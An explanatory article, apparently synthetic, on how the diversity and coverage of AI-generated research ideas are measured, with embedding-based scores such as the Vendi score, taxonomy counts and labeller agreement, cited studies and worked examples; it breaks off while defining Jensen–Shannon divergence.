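# Coverage and diversity metrics for AI-generated research ideas and agendas

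## What is measured when a set of research ideas is called diverse?

Coverage and diversity metrics describe a set of research ideas as a whole. A diversity metric measures how much the ideas differ from one another, and a coverage metric measures how much of a field they reach. Demand for both has grown because large language models now write thousands of research proposals and AI agents have started to carry them out. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) points out that most evaluations grade these proposals one at a time for novelty, feasibility or expert preference. But a set of 4,000 proposals could receive the same high grades whether it contained 4,000 distinct ideas or 200 ideas worded twenty ways each.

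### How a model comes to propose research

A model generates research ideas from a prompt, the written instruction it is given. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used a typical one in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared a model's ideas with those of working researchers. The prompt named a topic, such as making a model's answers more factual, and gave six example ideas in the desired format. It also included the titles and abstracts of ten papers, which the system drew at random from the most relevant ones it had found. Finally, it listed the titles of all the ideas the model had already produced and asked the model not to repeat them. They collected 4,000 rough ideas per topic this way. A full proposal in their study has seven fields: the title, the problem, why the problem deserves work, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, a few worked test cases, and a fallback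 in case the method fails. They modelled this template on guidelines for grant applications.

Other studies require less detail in each idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan ask the model only for a motivation (what gap the work would fill) and a method. They start from a published paper, identify the four to eight earlier papers it grew from, and give the model their titles and abstracts. Each idea from the model can therefore be paired with one that human researchers had from roughly the same reading. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, start from five related papers and mostly use agent frameworks, which are ready-made procedures built around a model. In one framework, the model criticises and revises its own drafts; in another, several agents with assigned roles discuss a proposal; in a third, competing hypotheses go through a tournament.

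These systems all stop once they have produced a proposal. An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes a method, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) runs five such agents in parallel on one fault of a small language model, such as its habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each agent reads a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its top choice as a short paper. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the agent trains the small model for about half an hour and sends it to a separate evaluator for a score. The result goes to a forum that all five agents can read, and the cycle repeats for up to 48 hours. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, described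 in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), uses a much tighter loop in which the agent changes some code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

The order of an automated researcher's ideas matters when measuring their diversity, because its tenth idea depends on how the first nine performed. If its ideas grow more alike over time, it may be failing to generate new ones, or it may have found something that works.

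### Novelty, diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another. A pool is all the ideas produced by a source, which can be one model, several models, a team of agents or a human population. Coverage is how much of a stated reference space the pool reaches, where the reference space is a list of categories or a set of ideas chosen for the comparison. Novelty is a property of a single idea rather than a pool, and is how far that idea departs from earlier work.

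A set of research ideas can be novel without being diverse. Suppose engineers know ten families of methods for stopping a language model from making things up, and a model writes 100 proposals for the problem that appear in no existing paper. If all 100 are new ways of filtering the training data, which is one of the ten families, every proposal is novel but the set covers only a tenth of the families. Ten proposals copied from a textbook, one per family, would cover all ten without being novel. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, also warn that high novelty does not imply diversity. Asking a model to make each idea original is therefore not the same as asking it for a varied set.

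Diversity and coverage are easy to confuse because they usually rise together, but a pool of ideas can be diverse and still have low coverage. Suppose 100 proposals could draw on ten families of approaches, but half of them filter the training data and the other half attach a search engine to the finished model. About half of all possible pairs then combine two very different approaches, so the average difference between proposals may be large, yet the pool reaches only two of the ten families. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in studying ideas for new products for college students. It measures diversity as the distance in meaning between the ideas in a set, and coverage as how completely a pool fills the space of ideas as it grows from 100 to 1,000, with human ideas as the reference.

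The names of published metrics do not always match these definitions. Tang and Yang's "exploration breadth" is the average distance between ideas in the same research area, which is diversity. In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) define "semantic coverage" as the number of distinct research directions among the solutions an agent has tried. This number becomes coverage as defined here only when it is divided by the total number of directions.

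### Unit, representation, comparison and source

Measuring the diversity of a set of research ideas requires choosing what to count, how to represent it, what to compare it with, and whose ideas to include. Different choices can make the same output look broad or narrow.

The unit counted might be a title, a whole proposal, a code edit or a finished paper, and the choice can change the result. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an agent tests four programs in a row, but the first three are versions of one approach, so the four programs cover only two research directions. In a loop like *autoresearch* the natural unit is the code edit, and a hundred adjustments to one setting would count as a hundred items. An agent may also set out to test one method and write a program that does another. Choi and colleagues' system includes an auditing step that compares the idea with the program and,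 where they differ, rewrites the idea to fit. Without such a check, a count of ideas will include approaches that nobody tried. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compares the artifacts an agent submits by how similarly they function, without using the written idea.

The representation comes next, and it is nearly always an embedding or a category. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model called an encoder assigns to a text. The encoder is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, depends only on the directions of the arrows. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles, so the texts have almost nothing in common as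 far as the embeddings show. Many studies use one minus the similarity as a distance. Si and colleagues used the similarity to remove duplicates, counting two ideas as the same if it was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after looking through pairs of ideas by hand.

Embeddings need no prior list of topics, and a computer can compare thousands of them in seconds, but a low diversity score doesn't show which approaches are missing. Sorting ideas into categories does show this. Someone draws up a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories, and a person or a model assigns each idea to one of them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan use seven kinds of research gap and seven kinds of contribution. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, sort methods into eleven families, including "other". The disadvantage is that whoever writes the list decides in advance which differences matter, and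 two ideas in the same family count as the same, however different they are.

A diversity score also needs a baseline. An average distance of 0.5 can't be called high or low on its own, since the figure depends on the encoder and on how wide the topic is. Some studies compare a pool only with other AI pools, or with itself at an earlier time, which is enough to show that one set-up is narrower than another. Calling AI ideas narrow in general requires a fair comparison with human ideas. Tang and Yang draw one human paper from the same research area for each AI idea, so that both sets are the same size. This comparison is still uneven, because a published paper has been through months of work and review, while the AI idea is a draft. The remaining option is to compare the pool with a list of research agendas, meaning continuing programmes of work that each have a shared goal and approach. Such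 a list can include agendas that neither the model nor the human sample covers, which a comparison between the two pools would miss.

Measured diversity also depends on the source of the ideas. Si and colleagues had 49 experts from 26 institutions write one idea each, whereas the AI ideas all came from one system. A pool from many people includes the differences between them, while a pool from one model run includes only the variation within that run. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by comparing simulated groups of ten people with groups of ten model participants, with each participant giving ten ideas. It also analyzes first ideas separately, because they are free of fixation, the tendency of a participant's later ideas to stay close to earlier ones. A source can therefore lack diversity because its members start with similar ideas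 or because each member fixates on earlier ideas, and a single diversity score for the whole pool doesn't separate the two.

The same four choices in some of these studies:

| Study | Unit | Representation | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang | research question with method | embedding | human papers in the same area | five models in five frameworks |
| Chen, Zhao and Cohan | motivation with method | two sets of seven categories | the published idea from the same reading | nine model settings, each on its own |
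| Terwiesch and colleagues | product idea | embedding | human product ideas | models from several vendors, alone and pooled |
| Wen and colleagues | method an agent proposes | eleven method families | teams with and without assigned directions | nine copies of one model |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | method an agent proposes | method families drawn up for each problem | the same team over time | five copies of one model |

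### Why breadth matters, and when it may not

Ten copies of one model share the same training, whereas ten people bring different educations to a problem. Given the same prompt and reading, the copies are likely to propose similar ideas, and running all ten experiments then teaches the laboratory little more than running one, although repeats do help average out noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study by Wen and colleagues, describes giving each of nine copies a different and deliberately vague starting point. One was to use tools for looking inside a model, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse", after the statistic they use for how evenly ideas spread over the families.

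Chen, Wen and Kirchner rely on the shared forum and leaderboard instead, so that agents build on each other's work rather than reinvent it. Seeing the best method so far could discourage an agent from repeating it, but might also encourage the agent to try only similar methods.

Duplicated work shows up in the logs, but a direction that no copy of the model tries leaves no record, and every copy shares the model's blind spots. Philosophers of science raised a similar concern about human communities. Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, held that a community may want to keep a diversity of views even when it would be reasonable for every member to agree, because if everyone backs the most likely theory, nobody works on the alternative that might turn out to be right.

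The value of breadth depends on how rare good directions are. Choi and colleagues calculate how many directions are needed by an agent that doesn't know beforehand which ones are good. If one direction in twenty comes close to the best achievable result, trying about 14 distinct directions is enough for an even chance of hitting a good one, and about 60 is enough for a 95% chance. These figures are conservative overestimates. If there are exactly twenty directions and one is good, ten tries give an even chance. The figures also depend heavily on the assumption of ignorance, since a researcher who can tell in advance that half of the directions are hopeless needs to try far fewer.

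The same analysis also supports concentrating on fewer directions in some cases. When many directions are about equally good, or when everyone already knows the right strategy and the gains come from careful implementation, trying more directions helps little and leaves fewer experiments for refining the current one. Choi and colleagues give the example of sorting numbers quickly, where the overall algorithm is largely settled and progress comes from the code. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that how widely their agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. In the philosophy of science, an influential 2009 model by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon seemed to show that science gains from researchers who deliberately avoid the paths of others. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, replied that seeking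 out novel approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the earlier model had not established a reason to divide the labour at all.

Whether a narrow pool is bad depends largely on how it became narrow. A team of agents that tested all ten families in the invented example and dropped nine for poor results now has the same diversity score as a team that only ever worked on data filtering. A reader can distinguish the two teams only from the record of what each tried earlier.

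## How is a diversity score computed from text embeddings?

To score the diversity of a pool of ideas, researchers put the texts into a common form, use an encoder to turn each text into an embedding, compute the similarity of every pair, and summarise the similarities in one number. Methods differ most in this last step. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 ways of summarising the similarities, some of which rank the same pools in opposite orders.

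### From texts to a table of similarities

Putting ideas in a common form matters because encoders respond to layout and phrasing as well as content. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, require every proposal in their study of AI teams to have a title, a motivation, a core hypothesis and a sketch of the method, so that differences in format aren't counted as differences in ideas. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, use a title and four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. They embed the whole idea and also compute diversity for each part, which can show whether a pool of ideas varies in its problems or only in its methods.

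If every embedding is rescaled to length 1, the cosine similarity of two ideas is the sum of the products of their embeddings' matching entries. A pool of $n$ ideas has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 ideas give 1,225 similarities and 1,000 ideas give about half a million. These similarities fill an $n \times n$ table $K$, with 1s on the diagonal because each idea is identical to itself. The usual scores depend only on $K$, so if the encoder gives two different methods nearly the same embedding, no later step can recover the difference.

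### Five ways to summarise the table

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of ideas $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$ for their distance.

The simplest score is the share of non-duplicates. Choose a threshold $\tau$, go through the pool in order, and keep an idea only if its similarity to every idea already kept is at most $\tau$. Then

$$U_\tau = \frac{\text{number of ideas kept}}{n}.$$

Si and colleagues used this kind of rule, with a threshold of 0.8. The result can depend on the order of the pool. Suppose idea b is a near-duplicate of both a and c, but a and c are not near-duplicates of each other. The procedure keeps a and c if it starts from a, but only b if it starts from b. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, list a version without this problem, which is the size of the largest group of ideas that all lie further apart than the threshold. Finding that group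 is impractically slow for large pools.

A cluster count instead links every pair of ideas whose similarity is above the threshold and counts the connected groups, $C_\tau$. Ideas a, b and c now form one cluster whatever their order. However, a long chain of small variations also merges into one cluster, even if its two ends have little in common. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* reports this count divided by $n$, as the percentage of unique concepts. Some other clustering methods need the number of clusters in advance, so they can measure how evenly a pool fills its clusters but not how many there are.

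Mean pairwise cosine distance needs no threshold:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

It is the most common embedding score for text, and Wang and colleagues used it on 45,000 research ideas. Mean distance to the nearest neighbour keeps only the closest match for each idea:

$$d_{\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}.$$

(Measured from each human idea to the nearest AI idea, the same distance gives a coverage score instead.)

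The Vendi score comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, who adapted it from ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Ten equally common species give 10. If one species makes up nearly the whole population, the result is close to 1, however many rare species there are. Ideas don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng use the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ in place of the shares. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pool lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and together they add up to 1. The score is

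$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. A pool of $n$ identical ideas scores 1, and a pool of $n$ ideas with zero similarity to one another scores $n$.

### An example with four ideas

Set A and set B each contain four ideas. Set A has two near-duplicate ways of filtering training data and two near-duplicate ways of attaching a search engine. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0 between ideas from different pairs. In set B, every pair of ideas has a similarity of 0.3, as four separate approaches to one topic might.

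Each set has six pairs. In A, two of them have distance 0.1 and four have distance 1, which averages to 4.2/6 = 0.70. In B, all six distances are 0.7, so the average is also 0.70.

For the Vendi score, the eigenvalues of $K/4$ in set A are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. Their entropy is 0.892, so the score is $e^{0.892}$, or about 2.44. Friedman and Dieng prove that when a pool splits into equal-sized groups with no similarity between them, its score is the number of groups times the geometric mean of the groups' scores. This gives the same answer more directly, since a near-duplicate pair scores 1.22 on its own and two unrelated pairs therefore score 2.44. In set B the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.175, so the entropy is 1.269 and the score is about 3.56.

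| Score | Set A | Set B | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-duplicates at 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | ideas that stay below the threshold |
| Clusters at 0.8 | 2 | 4 | groups with no chain of near-duplicates between them |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.70 | 0.70 | distance between any two ideas |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0.10 | 0.70 | the absence of close copies |
| Vendi score | 2.44 | 3.56 | many directions, evenly filled |

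Mean pairwise distance misses the duplication because the large distances between the two pairs offset the small ones within them. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an extreme case with 16 points in a square. Placing four points in each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over the square gives 0.71. A pool of research ideas with a few clumps at the extremes of a field and nothing in between would score high for the same reason.

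The average distance also rises more slowly as a pool gets broader. If a large pool divides equally among $m$ unrelated families of methods, and the ideas within each family are identical, the average distance is about $1 - 1/m$. Going from ten families to twenty raises the average distance only from 0.90 to 0.95 but doubles the Vendi score.

Nearest-neighbour distance detects copies but ignores how much each idea differs from the rest of the set. Eight very different ideas, each written twice, score 0, the same as sixteen copies of one idea. Threshold scores depend on the similarity threshold chosen. At 0.8, B has twice as many distinct ideas as A. At 0.25, every pair in B counts as a duplicate, so B has one distinct idea and A has two.

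The Vendi score handles both sets sensibly, but it can fall when items become more different. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three conditions for a diversity measure: it should rise whenever distances grow, it should fall more when an item is replaced by a duplicate than by anything else, and it should change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. In their counterexample for Vendi, a point moves away from two others and the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the embeddings in that example point in partly opposite directions, which should be rare among ideas on one topic. A more practical limitation is that nonsense can be extremely diverse, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

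Su and colleagues tested the effect of these differences on realistic data. They divide diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset contains), balance (how evenly it fills them), and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changed, first from artificial points and then from Wikipedia sentences. Every dataset had 10,000 items. They checked whether each score put the five datasets in the right order.

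No score responded to just one component. On the Wikipedia text, mean pairwise distance had about half the correlation with the correct order that it had on artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. Graph entropy, which is computed from a network built over the embeddings, did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88. Nearest-neighbour distance, one of the scores they recommend for variety, reached 0.82, and Vendi reached 0.77. These results are for single sentences, so they are only suggestive for a page-long proposal.

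### Do the scores agree with experts?

Chen, Tong and colleagues checked their scores against human judgement on research proposals. Five doctoral students in AI each compared 100 pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which system had produced them, and picked the set with the more diverse research ideas. The Vendi score agreed with the majority in 87% of cases, mean pairwise distance in 81%, and a third score, "structural disorder", in 82%. Random guessing would agree in 50%.

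These are good results, but the differences between the scores are weak evidence for preferring one over another. If all five students judged the same 100 pairs, as a majority vote requires, Vendi's lead is only five or six pairs. The other two scores, structural disorder and mean pairwise distance, are also nearly the same measure. Structural disorder is one minus the average similarity between each idea and the mean embedding of the pool. When every embedding has length 1, that average similarity is the square root of the mean of all the entries in $K$, so it contains the same information as mean pairwise distance. Sets A and B both have a structural disorder of 0.31.

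The choice of pairs limits the result more. Students only compared sets of proposals from AI teams organised in different ways, such as a group with a leader and a group of equals. All the proposals followed the same four-part form, and no student compared an AI set with a human one. The 87% therefore supports using the Vendi score to rank AI set-ups that write in the same style, but it provides no evidence about whether scores for human and AI writing are comparable.

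*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement on individual ideas. Twelve participants with engineering experience saw a product design, such as a measuring cup for blind people, and chose which of two variants was closer to it. Similarity between whole-text embeddings matched the majority choice in 51–52% of cases, barely better than chance. Adding a short description of how each idea worked raised this to 56%. The paper's own method uses a language model to split each idea into purposes, mechanisms and implementations, then compares those parts separately. It matched 87% of the choices, although the test probably favours it because the variants were made by changing the same kinds of parts.

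Accuracy varied widely with what the variants changed. When both variants changed the implementation but only one also changed the core mechanism, the embeddings were right in 94% of cases. When both kept the mechanism and one changed a supporting feature, they were right in 5%, and when one changed only the implementation, in 3%. These last two figures are too far below 50% to be noise. One likely cause is that a variant that keeps the whole idea has to be reworded to count as a variant, while a variant with one part changed can keep most of the original sentence.

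Yang and colleagues also used each method to choose ten ideas to add to an existing set of 40. The embedding method repeatedly chose the candidate furthest from its nearest neighbour. Experts rated its choices 2.12 out of 5 for novelty relative to the existing ideas, compared with 3.37 for the structural method's. An idea can apparently be far from all the others in embedding space and still seem repetitive to an engineer.

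These findings are compatible with the 87% for Vendi. A comparison of two proposal sets draws on many pairs, and errors on individual pairs partly cancel if they are equally likely in either direction. Sets from different team structures may also differ in core mechanism, which embeddings capture well. But an error that pushes all the pairs from one source in the same direction doesn't cancel, and a consistent writing style could cause such an error.

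### How embeddings affect the human–AI gap

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* uses ideas for fitness products to show how writing style affects embedding similarity. Two people suggested eating plenty of fruit or vegetables every day, but they worded it differently, and their ideas had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. If these examples are typical, diversity scores computed from embeddings are too high for pools of human ideas and too low for pools of AI ideas.

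The paper then measured the same pools of 100 ideas with both embeddings and categories, using 100 random draws of its ten-person groups and 100 of the matching GPT-4o groups. To put the different scores on one scale, it divided the human–AI gap by the typical variation between draws.

| Measure | Human mean | AI mean | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean of the other ideas (embedding) | 11.53 | 7.01 | 16.40 |
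| Unique concepts at 0.8 (embedding) | 99.3% | 86.4% | 4.59 |
| Categories reached | 26.3 | 18.8 | 6.82 |
| Combinations of categories reached | 59.2 | 39.5 | 5.03 |
| Mean pairwise category distance | 2.40 | 2.05 | 6.62 |

The human pools score as more diverse on all five measures. The standardised gap is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large on the first embedding measure as on the category measures, which fits the worry about writing style. But the second embedding measure gives the smallest gap in the table, partly because human pools of this size already consist almost entirely of unique concepts and have little room to score higher.

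The standardised gap of 16.40 is also partly a result of how stable the first measure is. A standardised gap grows when scores vary little from draw to draw, and this measure averages over all 100 ideas, so its standard deviation for the AI pools is only 0.12. As a plain ratio, the human score is 1.64 times the AI score on that measure, 1.15 times on unique concepts, and between 1.17 and 1.50 times on the categories. The embedding figure is still the highest, but not by a factor of three. The paper does not give a single true gap or a factor by which embeddings inflate it. Its results support the claim that the human pools were more diverse, but leave the size of the difference open.

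### What changes the score when the ideas stay the same

Similarity scores from different encoders fall in very different ranges. *HindSight* (2026) embeds AI and machine-learning texts with SPECTER2, an encoder trained on citation links between papers, and finds similarities concentrated between 0.91 and 0.98. It therefore sets its matching threshold at 0.96. A threshold of 0.8, which looks reasonable with another encoder, would have matched practically every pair of texts.

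The Vendi score, which is meant to be the effective number of distinct ideas, has no threshold but still depends on the encoder. If one encoder gave every pair among 50 ideas a similarity of 0.3, the score would be about 27. If another encoder gave every pair a similarity of 0.94, the score for the same ideas would be about 1.6.

Changing the encoder can also change the order of the pools. Chen, Tong and colleagues recomputed their scores with BGE, an open-source encoder, in place of OpenAI's. The Vendi score of their most diverse team structure dropped from 8.08 to 5.85. Two of the five structures swapped places, although they write that the order stayed the same. Teams of mixed seniority scored above teams without roles with OpenAI's encoder (6.08 against 5.57) and slightly below them with BGE (4.13 against 4.14). The most and least diverse structures were the same with both encoders.

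An encoder can also measure the wrong kind of diversity. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 written by language models on the same prompts. With an encoder for meaning, the Vendi scores are close, at 89.0 for humans and 83.8 for the models, perhaps partly because the shared prompts fix the range of topics. With an encoder for writing style, the human score is about twice the models' score, at 3.3 and 1.57. The two encoders have different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. Any similarity measure depends on a choice of features, and people make that choice when they pick an encoder, sometimes without noticing.

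Some methods split a long text into pieces, embed each piece and average the results, and this averaging alone can make long texts look alike. If every sentence on a topic has a similarity of 0.3 to every other sentence, whether or not they come from the same proposal, then two one-sentence ideas have a similarity of 0.3, but two ten-sentence proposals have a similarity of 0.81, which makes them duplicates under the 0.8 rule. The similarity rises because averaging cancels the details that distinguish the sentences and keeps the topic they share. In real proposals, sentences resemble each other more than they resemble those of other proposals, so the true effect is smaller, but it is still a good reason not to compare one-line ideas with full proposals.

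A shared template has a similar effect. Identical headings and stock phrases tend to raise the similarity between every pair of texts. If both pools use the template, both diversity scores fall, but differences in format no longer affect the comparison. If only the AI ideas use it, the AI pool looks less diverse for a reason unrelated to its ideas.

Pool size affects some scores far more than others. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, the share of unique concepts for GPT-4o was 86.4% in pools of 100 ideas but 47.8% in the full pool of 990, which has about 99 times as many pairs of ideas that could match. The human share fell only from 99.3% to 98.8%, so the gap between humans and GPT-4o grew from 13 percentage points to 51. Distance from the mean of the other ideas stayed nearly constant for both.

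The Vendi score can't exceed the number of ideas, and it keeps rising for some time as a pool grows. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) shows that with cosine similarity, the number of items needed for a stable score is proportional to the length of the embeddings. In its test on images, with embeddings of 768 numbers, the score had nearly settled by 5,000 items. With the Gaussian kernel, another common similarity function, it was still rising at 20,000. Studies of research ideas often have 50 or 100 ideas per topic. Their Vendi scores describe those pools and would be higher with more ideas from the same source, so a fair comparison needs pools of equal size. Ospanov and Farnia find that a related score, 1 divided by the average squared similarity, converges faster. For the four-idea sets it gives 2.21 and 3.15, which ranks them in the same order as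 the Vendi score.

A diversity score depends on how the pool of ideas was assembled as well as on its size. Wang and colleagues had models read sets of eight papers and write five ideas from each set. Ideas from a single set were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without any reading. But when 50 ideas from different sets were pooled, four of the five methods of choosing papers made the pool 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse. Whether retrieving papers raises or lowers measured diversity therefore depends on which ideas are pooled.

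### What a careful study reports

To recompute a diversity score, a reader needs the exact encoder, the text that went into it (title, summary or full proposal, with typical lengths), and the formula. The metric's name isn't enough, since Su and colleagues found that one paper used "Remote-Clique" for the sum of pairwise distances and another used it for their mean. The reader also needs to know how many ideas are in the pool, how many came from each person or session, and whether they shared a prompt or reading list.

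Researchers should justify a threshold using pairs of ideas that someone has read, scored with the encoder in use. They should also report results at a few nearby thresholds so that readers can see whether the ranking changes. Repeating the analysis with a second encoder is an easy check of the same kind. Resampling pools of equal size gives a sense of how much the score varies by chance, provided each draw keeps ideas from the same participant or session together, because those ideas are not independent observations.

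Whole-text embeddings may be the wrong tool when fine differences matter. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a language model compare summaries of research ideas on separate slots, such as the type of contribution and the research plan. It weights each slot by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that slot. If half of them match, the weight is 1, and if one in sixteen does, the weight is 4. The diversity of a pool is one minus the weighted share of slots that a proposal has in common with its neighbours, averaged over the proposals. Sharing a research plan therefore lowers the score much more than sharing a type of contribution. The method relies on a model to judge the matches, though, and Yang and colleagues warn that such judges can give different answers when they see the same ideas again.

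Researchers also need to check any of these scores against human judgments of the same comparison the study makes. If a study compares human and AI ideas, experts should compare the diversity of equally sized pools of each, without knowing which is which, after an editor has put both into the same format and style.

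## How are research ideas sorted into a taxonomy, and what do the counts show?

Sorting ideas into categories avoids one weakness of embeddings, because two proposals with the same content should get the same label however they are worded. But the result depends on who wrote the categories and how well the labeller applies them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan used this method in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* to compare ideas from nine language models with the ideas behind 11,683 published papers. About half of the models' ideas fell into one category, compared with an eighth of the human ideas.

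### Building the list of categories

Chen, Zhao and Cohan started their taxonomy from general principles, using the advice that four American agencies (NSF, NIH, AHRQ and DARPA) publish on writing proposals and finding research gaps. From this they drafted 11 reasons for doing a study and 9 ways of contributing. They tried the draft on 150 papers, with an "other" option for anything that didn't fit. They then merged overlapping labels, split labels that mixed the reason for a study with its method, and removed labels that only made sense in one field. The final version has seven "opportunity patterns" and seven "method paradigms", listed in the two columns below. Any pattern can go with any paradigm.

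| Opportunity pattern: why the study is needed | Method paradigm: how it contributes |
|---|---|
| Puzzle: evidence conflicts, or something fails unexpectedly | Synthesis: integrate or reconcile separate lines of work |
| Explanation gap: nobody knows why something happens | Wider scope: make earlier work apply under weaker assumptions |
| Scope mismatch: earlier work assumes too narrow a setting | Robustification: reduce failures, bias or uncertainty |
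| Evidence gap: the field lacks a way to measure or compare | Formal derivation: give a theorem, model or definition |
| Bridge: separate literatures or methods need connecting | Empirical mapping: measure, benchmark or compare |
| Failure or risk: existing approaches are unreliable or unsafe | Artifact: build a tool, device, material or system |
| Resource bottleneck: cost, data or time limits progress | Optimisation: search, tune or make more efficient |

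The labeller gives each idea a primary label from each column, and the comparison uses only these labels. The final labelling instructions have no "other" option, so an idea that fits none of the seven categories still goes into one.

*IdeaTaste* instead built its list of tags from papers. A model read the 2025 papers in a research area and tagged each paper's tasks and methods, reusing an existing tag where one fitted and adding a new one otherwise. A second pass and some manual editing merged duplicates. For research on automated science, this produced 318 task tags, such as "equation discovery", and 424 method tags, such as "multi-agent system".

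The level of detail in a taxonomy limits what a count can show, because having few categories makes most large pools of ideas look complete and having very many makes every pool look sparse. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* sorts product ideas by industry (9 categories), psychological need (9) and product form (10). If each idea gets one label of each kind, ten ideas can cover all 28 categories, but even 100 ideas with different combinations of labels would cover only 12% of the 810 possible combinations.

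### Checking the labeller

With one human idea and nine model ideas per paper, Chen, Zhao and Cohan had more than 100,000 ideas to sort, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the labeller. The usual check on such a labeller is to have people label a sample and see how often they agree with it. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because two labellers who both put nearly everything in one category will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

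$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected if each labeller kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two labellers agree on 80% of ideas. If both use four categories equally often, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.73. If both put 70% of ideas in one category and 10% in each of the others, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 52% and kappa is only 0.58. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement. The average kappa among its own three labelling models was 0.118, even though all three had identical instructions.

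Chen, Zhao and Cohan report much higher agreement. Two of them audited 150 annotations, and their average kappa with GPT-5.4-mini was 0.84 for opportunity patterns and 0.81 for method paradigms. But they saw the model's labels first and judged whether each was acceptable, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen labels from scratch. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators matched a model's labels 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions and 43.9% when they did not. When two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), however, hiding the model's answers lowered agreement only slightly.

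*IdeaTaste* ran a blind check on a related task. Three annotators read 40 pairs of idea summaries and decided whether the two ideas had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, without seeing a model's earlier judgments. The majority agreed with the model on 87.5% of pairs for the problem and 70% for the motivation. The model had marked half of the pairs as matching on each, so chance agreement was 50% and the kappas are 0.75 and 0.40. The opportunity patterns also classify motivation, which is a reason to suspect that a blind audit of those labels would give less than 0.84.

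### From counts to scores

Let $p_c$ be the share of a pool's ideas in category $c$, out of $k$ categories. The simplest coverage score is the share of categories touched, which is the number of categories with at least one idea divided by $k$. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the ideas are spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

It is 0 when every idea is in one category and 1 when all categories have equal shares. Neither score compares one pool with another. For that, Chen, Zhao and Cohan use two distances between a pool with shares $P$ and a pool with shares $Q$. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the differences:

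$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |P_c - Q_c|.$$

This is the share of ideas in one pool that would have to change category for the two pools to match. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each pool with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

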